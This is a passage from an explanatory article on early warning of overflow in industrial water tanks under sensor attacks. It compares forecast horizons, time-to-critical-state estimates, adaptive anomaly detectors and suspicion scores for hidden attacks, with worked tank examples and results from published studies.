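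Thirty successes in 30 attempts is also less conclusive than it looks. A system that misses one attack in ten would still catch 30 independent attacks in a row about 4% of the time, and repeated attacks on the same tank are probably not independent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only the kind of attack their own method can generate, and that other kinds need further investigation. The attacks also did not falsify the level readings, so the test did not cover forecasts that start from a false level.

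### How far ahead to forecast

A longer horizon gives more notice but makes false warnings more likely. The table shows this for the example tank, with forecasts that assume the inlet stays open. The last column gives the factor by which a model would have to overestimate the rise to cause a false warning at the end of a normal fill, when the water is at 0.8 m.

| Horizon | Water level at the warning | Longest lead time | Overestimate that causes a false warning |
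|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 1.085 m | 30 seconds | 20 times |
| 2 minutes | 1.04 m | 2 minutes | 5 times |
| 5 minutes | 0.95 m | 5 minutes | 2 times |
| 8 minutes | 0.86 m | 8 minutes | 1.25 times |
| 10 minutes | 0.80 m | 10 minutes | Any overestimate |

With a 30-second horizon, the warning comes when the water is 15 mm below the rim. For a steady rise, this is almost the same as lowering the plant's existing alarm limit by 15 mm, which requires no model. The forecast has an advantage when the rate varies, because it warns earlier if the tank is filling fast and not at all if it is draining.

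With a ten-minute horizon, the warning level drops to the high mark, where every normal fill ends. If the model overestimates the rise by 4%, a forecast made at 0.79 m, just before the valve closes, gives 1.102 m and triggers a false warning. If the tank then takes an hour to drain, it fills about 20 times a day and could produce a false warning each time.

Lengthening the prediction horizon from 30 seconds to five minutes adds almost no false warnings on this tank, because the model would have to predict twice the true rise to cause one. Most of the extra false warnings come from the last few minutes of the range. A 30-second horizon suits a detector, which needs small prediction errors to notice small shifts. Early warning can tolerate much larger errors, so using the 30-second model for both tasks gives up several minutes of notice.

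The forecast can also include the controller's rule that the inlet closes at 0.8 m. During a normal fill, the predicted level would then stop at 0.8 m and cause no warning. If the valve failed to close, the system could warn as soon as the water passed 0.8 m, almost ten minutes before the overflow. This works only if the controller receives the true level. If the controller's reading is frozen at 0.6 m, a forecast that applies the rule to the true level wrongly predicts that the valve will close.

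### Time to a critical state

A system can estimate how long the plant has before it reaches a dangerous condition, instead of testing whether a forecast crosses a limit. Carcano, Coletta and colleagues proposed an early version in *A Multidimensional Critical State Analysis for Detecting Intrusions in SCADA Systems* (2011). Engineers describe each dangerous condition as a logical expression, such as "inlet open and level above 1.0 m", and the system measures how far the plant's current state is from the nearest one. Carcano tested the idea with a prototype intrusion detector in *Advanced security aspects on Industrial Control Network* (2013).

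A distance alone does not show how soon the danger will arrive. Castellanos and Zhou (2019), in *A Modular Hybrid Learning Approach for Black-Box Security Testing of CPS*, added the rate of change:

time to critical state = distance to the critical state ÷ rate of change

Suppose the water is at 0.95 m, 150 mm below its safe limit, and rising by 0.5 mm a second. At that rate it will reach the limit in 150 ÷ 0.5, or 300 seconds. Warning whenever this time falls below five minutes gives the same alarms as a five-minute forecast that assumes a constant rate, but operators also see a countdown and can judge how urgent the warning is.

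The estimated time until the level leaves its safe range is sensitive to sensor jitter. Suppose each level reading can be wrong by up to 2 mm. If the system calculates the rate from two readings ten seconds apart, the rate could come out between 0.1 and 0.9 mm a second, and the estimated time between just under 3 minutes and 25 minutes. With readings a minute apart, the estimated time narrows to between about 4.4 and 5.8 minutes, but the calculated rate then takes a minute to fully reflect a valve opening.

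#### Times for SWaT's tanks

Hau, Castellanos and Zhou (2019), in *Evaluating Cascading Impact of Attacks on Resilience of Industrial Control Systems*, used a model of the plant's flows and control rules to calculate the shortest possible times for SWaT's tanks.

| Tank | Highest normal level to overflow | Lowest normal level to empty |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 14.0 minutes | 18.4 minutes |
| Stage 3 | 7.5 minutes | 32.3 minutes |
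| Stage 4 | 8.2 minutes | 42.1 minutes |

The example tank's ten minutes fall within the range for overflow. Because the tanks differ, each needs its own horizon. If forecasts assume the worst case, a ten-minute horizon would trigger a warning at the top of every normal cycle in stages three and four, but not in stage one.

A stage without a tank leaves no time for a warning. When Hau and colleagues simulated switching off the stage-one pumps, flow into stage two stopped at once, but flow out of stage three continued until that stage's tank was empty. They recommend a tank in every stage to give operators more time. Changing the control settings can also help. Lowering the example tank's high mark from 0.80 to 0.65 m would add five minutes before an overflow without any forecasting, but it would halve the tank's working volume.

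#### Matching the warning to the response

*Critical-time metric for risk analysis against sharp input anomalies* (2023) uses a related quantity, the critical time, as a design target for detectors. It is the longest time for which a system stays safe after an attack or fault begins. Detection and response must both fit within it:

detection delay + response time ≤ critical time

In the frozen-reading example, the critical time is 16 minutes and 40 seconds. If someone needs ten minutes to reach the tank and close the valve by hand, the alarm must come within 6 minutes and 40 seconds of the freeze. The detector's alarm 30 seconds after the freeze would leave plenty of time, but the warning two minutes before the critical time would be far too late. A warning 30 seconds before the critical time is useful mainly if equipment can close the valve automatically.

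### Detectors that react faster near the limit

The same reasoning suggests that a detector of false readings should accept more false alarms when the plant is close to danger than when it is far from it. Researchers have tried adjusting three settings.

In *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*, Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues (2016) change the detection threshold. They treat the choice as a game in which the defender sets the thresholds and an attacker who knows them picks the most damaging time to start the attack. The defender's loss is the cost of investigating false alarms plus the damage done before detection.

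In one example, a city water network, the damage from an attack rises with hourly demand. The best fixed threshold detected an attack after six hours and gave a loss of 181.86, in arbitrary units. With thresholds that changed during the day, the detection delay was 23 hours for the first eleven hours of the day, one hour around the midday peak and three hours in the evening. The loss fell to 138.88, and the damage from the worst attack fell from 99 to 39.

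The benefit of changing the threshold depends on the assumed costs, and it disappeared when each change cost 45 or more, compared with 10 in the main example. The false-alarm rates were also very high. False alarms, at a cost of 8 each, added 82.86 to the fixed threshold's loss, which implies about ten in 24 hourly checks.

Akowuah and Kong, in *Real-Time Adaptive Sensor Attack Detection in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), adjust the CUSUM allowance. They use the fastest change recorded for each sensor to calculate how soon the current reading could reach an unsafe value. They treat that time as the deadline for detection and look up an allowance that meets it in a table prepared in advance. In their tests on recordings from a car, raising the allowance from 0.2 to 0.8 increased the detection delay from 0.3 to 1.4 seconds for a constant shift, and from 0.4 to 4.6 seconds for a replayed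 recording. The allowance also affected false alarms, but the detector caught every simulated attack at settings in that range.

Suppose the example tank has a CUSUM threshold of 30 mm and a false reading adds 6 mm of error at each half-minute check. When the water is at 0.6 m, it takes at least 33 checks to reach the rim. An allowance of 5 mm is small enough, because the alarm comes after about 30 checks. At 1.0 m the water is only six checks from the rim, so the allowance must be no more than 1 mm.

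This calculation goes wrong if the level reading is the false one. If the water is at 1.0 m but the reading is 0.6 m, the method chooses the less sensitive 5 mm allowance and the alarm takes about 15 minutes, while the tank overflows in just over three.

*Adaptive Window-Based Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) partly avoids this problem. Its detector averages residuals over a recent window and shortens the window as the deadline approaches. It calculates the deadline from the latest data to have left the window, which it treats as genuine because it has finished checking them. A sudden false reading therefore cannot immediately distort the deadline, but a slowly growing error that has passed the checks can still distort it.

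Zhang and colleagues ran 100 simulations for each combination of five systems, including an aircraft and an electric motor, and three kinds of sensor attack. Across the 1,500 runs, a detector with a fixed window missed the deadline 1,132 times, and the adaptive detector missed it 96 times. However, the adaptive detector raised too many false alarms in 478 runs, compared with 224 for the fixed-window detector. Most of the adaptive detector's misses came from delayed readings on a turning vehicle, which they attribute to the attack's negligible effect on the vehicle.

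Another test used a model car travelling at 4 metres a second, with a false 2.5 added to its speed reading. The adaptive detector raised an alarm at the first step after the attack began, the fixed one only after the car had left its safe speed range. None of these tests involved water. Tanks change much more slowly than vehicles, so a plant would usually have time for a longer window, and the extra false alarms from a shorter one may be harder to justify.

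### When the level reading is false

Early warning is hardest when the false reading comes from the sensor meant to show the danger. If the example tank's reading is frozen at 0.6 m, the measured rate of change is zero and the estimated time to overflow is infinite, even with the water a centimetre below the rim. If someone makes the reading fall while the water rises, the tank appears to be getting safer. *Efficient Predictive Monitoring of Linear Time-Invariant Systems Under Stealthy Attacks* (2021) raises this objection to the usual estimates of distance and time, because a slow, hidden attack makes the estimated state drift from the true one.

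One remedy is to calculate the true level separately. Hau and colleagues' model of SWaT tracks both the real level and the level the controller receives. They checked it against a recorded attack that set the stage-three tank's reported level to a false 1,200 mm. The controllers cut the inflow in response, and the real level fell. When the attack ended, the genuine reading returned and matched the level the model had calculated.

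The simulation reproduced an attack whose details were already known, so it does not show that the model could have detected the false reading by itself. The simulation also became less accurate over time because it assumed constant flows and valves that switch instantly. Hau and colleagues suggest runs of about an hour, which is long enough to forecast an overflow in any of the three tanks from a recently checked starting level.

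#### Whether a hidden attack could reach an unsafe state

In *Grounds for Suspicion*, Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues (2021) assume that the readings may already be false. Their system calculates how far the plant's true state could be from the estimate without the detector raising an alarm. It warns if the true state could be near an unsafe one, even without any sign of an attack.

Most of the calculation happens in advance. From a linear model of the plant and the detector's settings, they compute a region around the estimated state that should contain the true state with 95% confidence, even during a hidden attack. With several physical quantities, the region is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. While the plant runs, the system forecasts the estimated state step by step, places the region around each forecast, and stops at the first step where the region overlaps an unsafe state. It then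 calculates a score:

suspicion = share of the region that is unsafe ÷ (1 + number of steps ahead)

If a fifth of the region is unsafe three steps ahead, for example, the score is 0.2 ÷ 4, or 0.05. A larger unsafe share or a shorter time raises the score. The system gives a low-level warning when damage could occur within 250 steps, or about 7.5 minutes. It gives a high-level warning when damage could occur within two steps, or about four seconds, and the score is at least 0.5.

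Azzam and colleagues tested this on a simulated chemical plant with two hidden attacks, each on a reactor sensor.

| Attack on | Attack began | High-level warning | Damage | Warning to damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid level | Hour 30 | Hour 48 | Hour 67 | 19 hours |
| Pressure | Hour 70 | Hour 75 | Hour 88 | 13 hours |

In the second case, operators had been lowering the pressure throughout, so an estimate based on distance alone would have shown the reactor moving away from danger.

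The high-level warning indicated that the worst possible attack could cause damage within seconds. The simulated attacks were much slower, which is why these lead times are much longer than the system's 15-minute forecast. The 19 hours therefore reflect how cautious the warning was as much as how early it was, and do not show that the system predicted the damage that far ahead.

The low-level warning was on most of the time before the first attack began. Azzam and colleagues recognise that this could make it hard to use. They suggest responding to it by saving controller settings and access logs, which an attack might otherwise destroy, and reducing or stopping the collection if nothing turns up. This is reasonable for an automatic system with cheap storage, but a warning that is on so often gives operators almost no information about the current risk.

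The high-level warning is more promising, since in the first test it came only after the attack had started. Azzam and colleagues do not report false-positive rates, arguing that the system is not meant to replace a detector. But they propose responses such as switching to a backup controller, so a plant would need to know how often it would switch unnecessarily, and two simulated attacks are not enough to estimate that.

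#### The same idea on a tank

A fixed region works only for a process that settles by itself. Because a tank's level doesn't, its region has to widen until someone measures the true level. Suppose the example tank has a CUSUM detector with a threshold of 30 mm and an allowance of 2 mm, and operators want five minutes' notice of any possible overflow. The warning must come on when the reading, plus the largest possible hidden error, plus the rise from five minutes of filling, reaches the rim.

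| Time since someone checked the level | Largest hidden error | Reading at which the warning comes on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 30 mm | 0.92 m |
| 30 minutes | 150 mm | 0.80 m |
| 60 minutes | 270 mm | 0.68 m |
| 105 minutes | 450 mm | 0.50 m |

After half an hour, the warning comes on at the end of every normal fill. After 105 minutes, it stays on throughout the normal cycle. This is the tank's equivalent of Azzam and colleagues' low-level warning. A tighter alarm threshold would only delay the permanent warning, by about four minutes at 15 mm.

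Operators can use the warning to work out how often someone needs to check the tank. A check every half hour would keep the warning off during normal operation. A second, independent level sensor could check the tank continuously. With the previous section's 20 mm limit on the gap between the two readings, the five-minute warning would come on at 0.93 m, well above the levels in the normal cycle.
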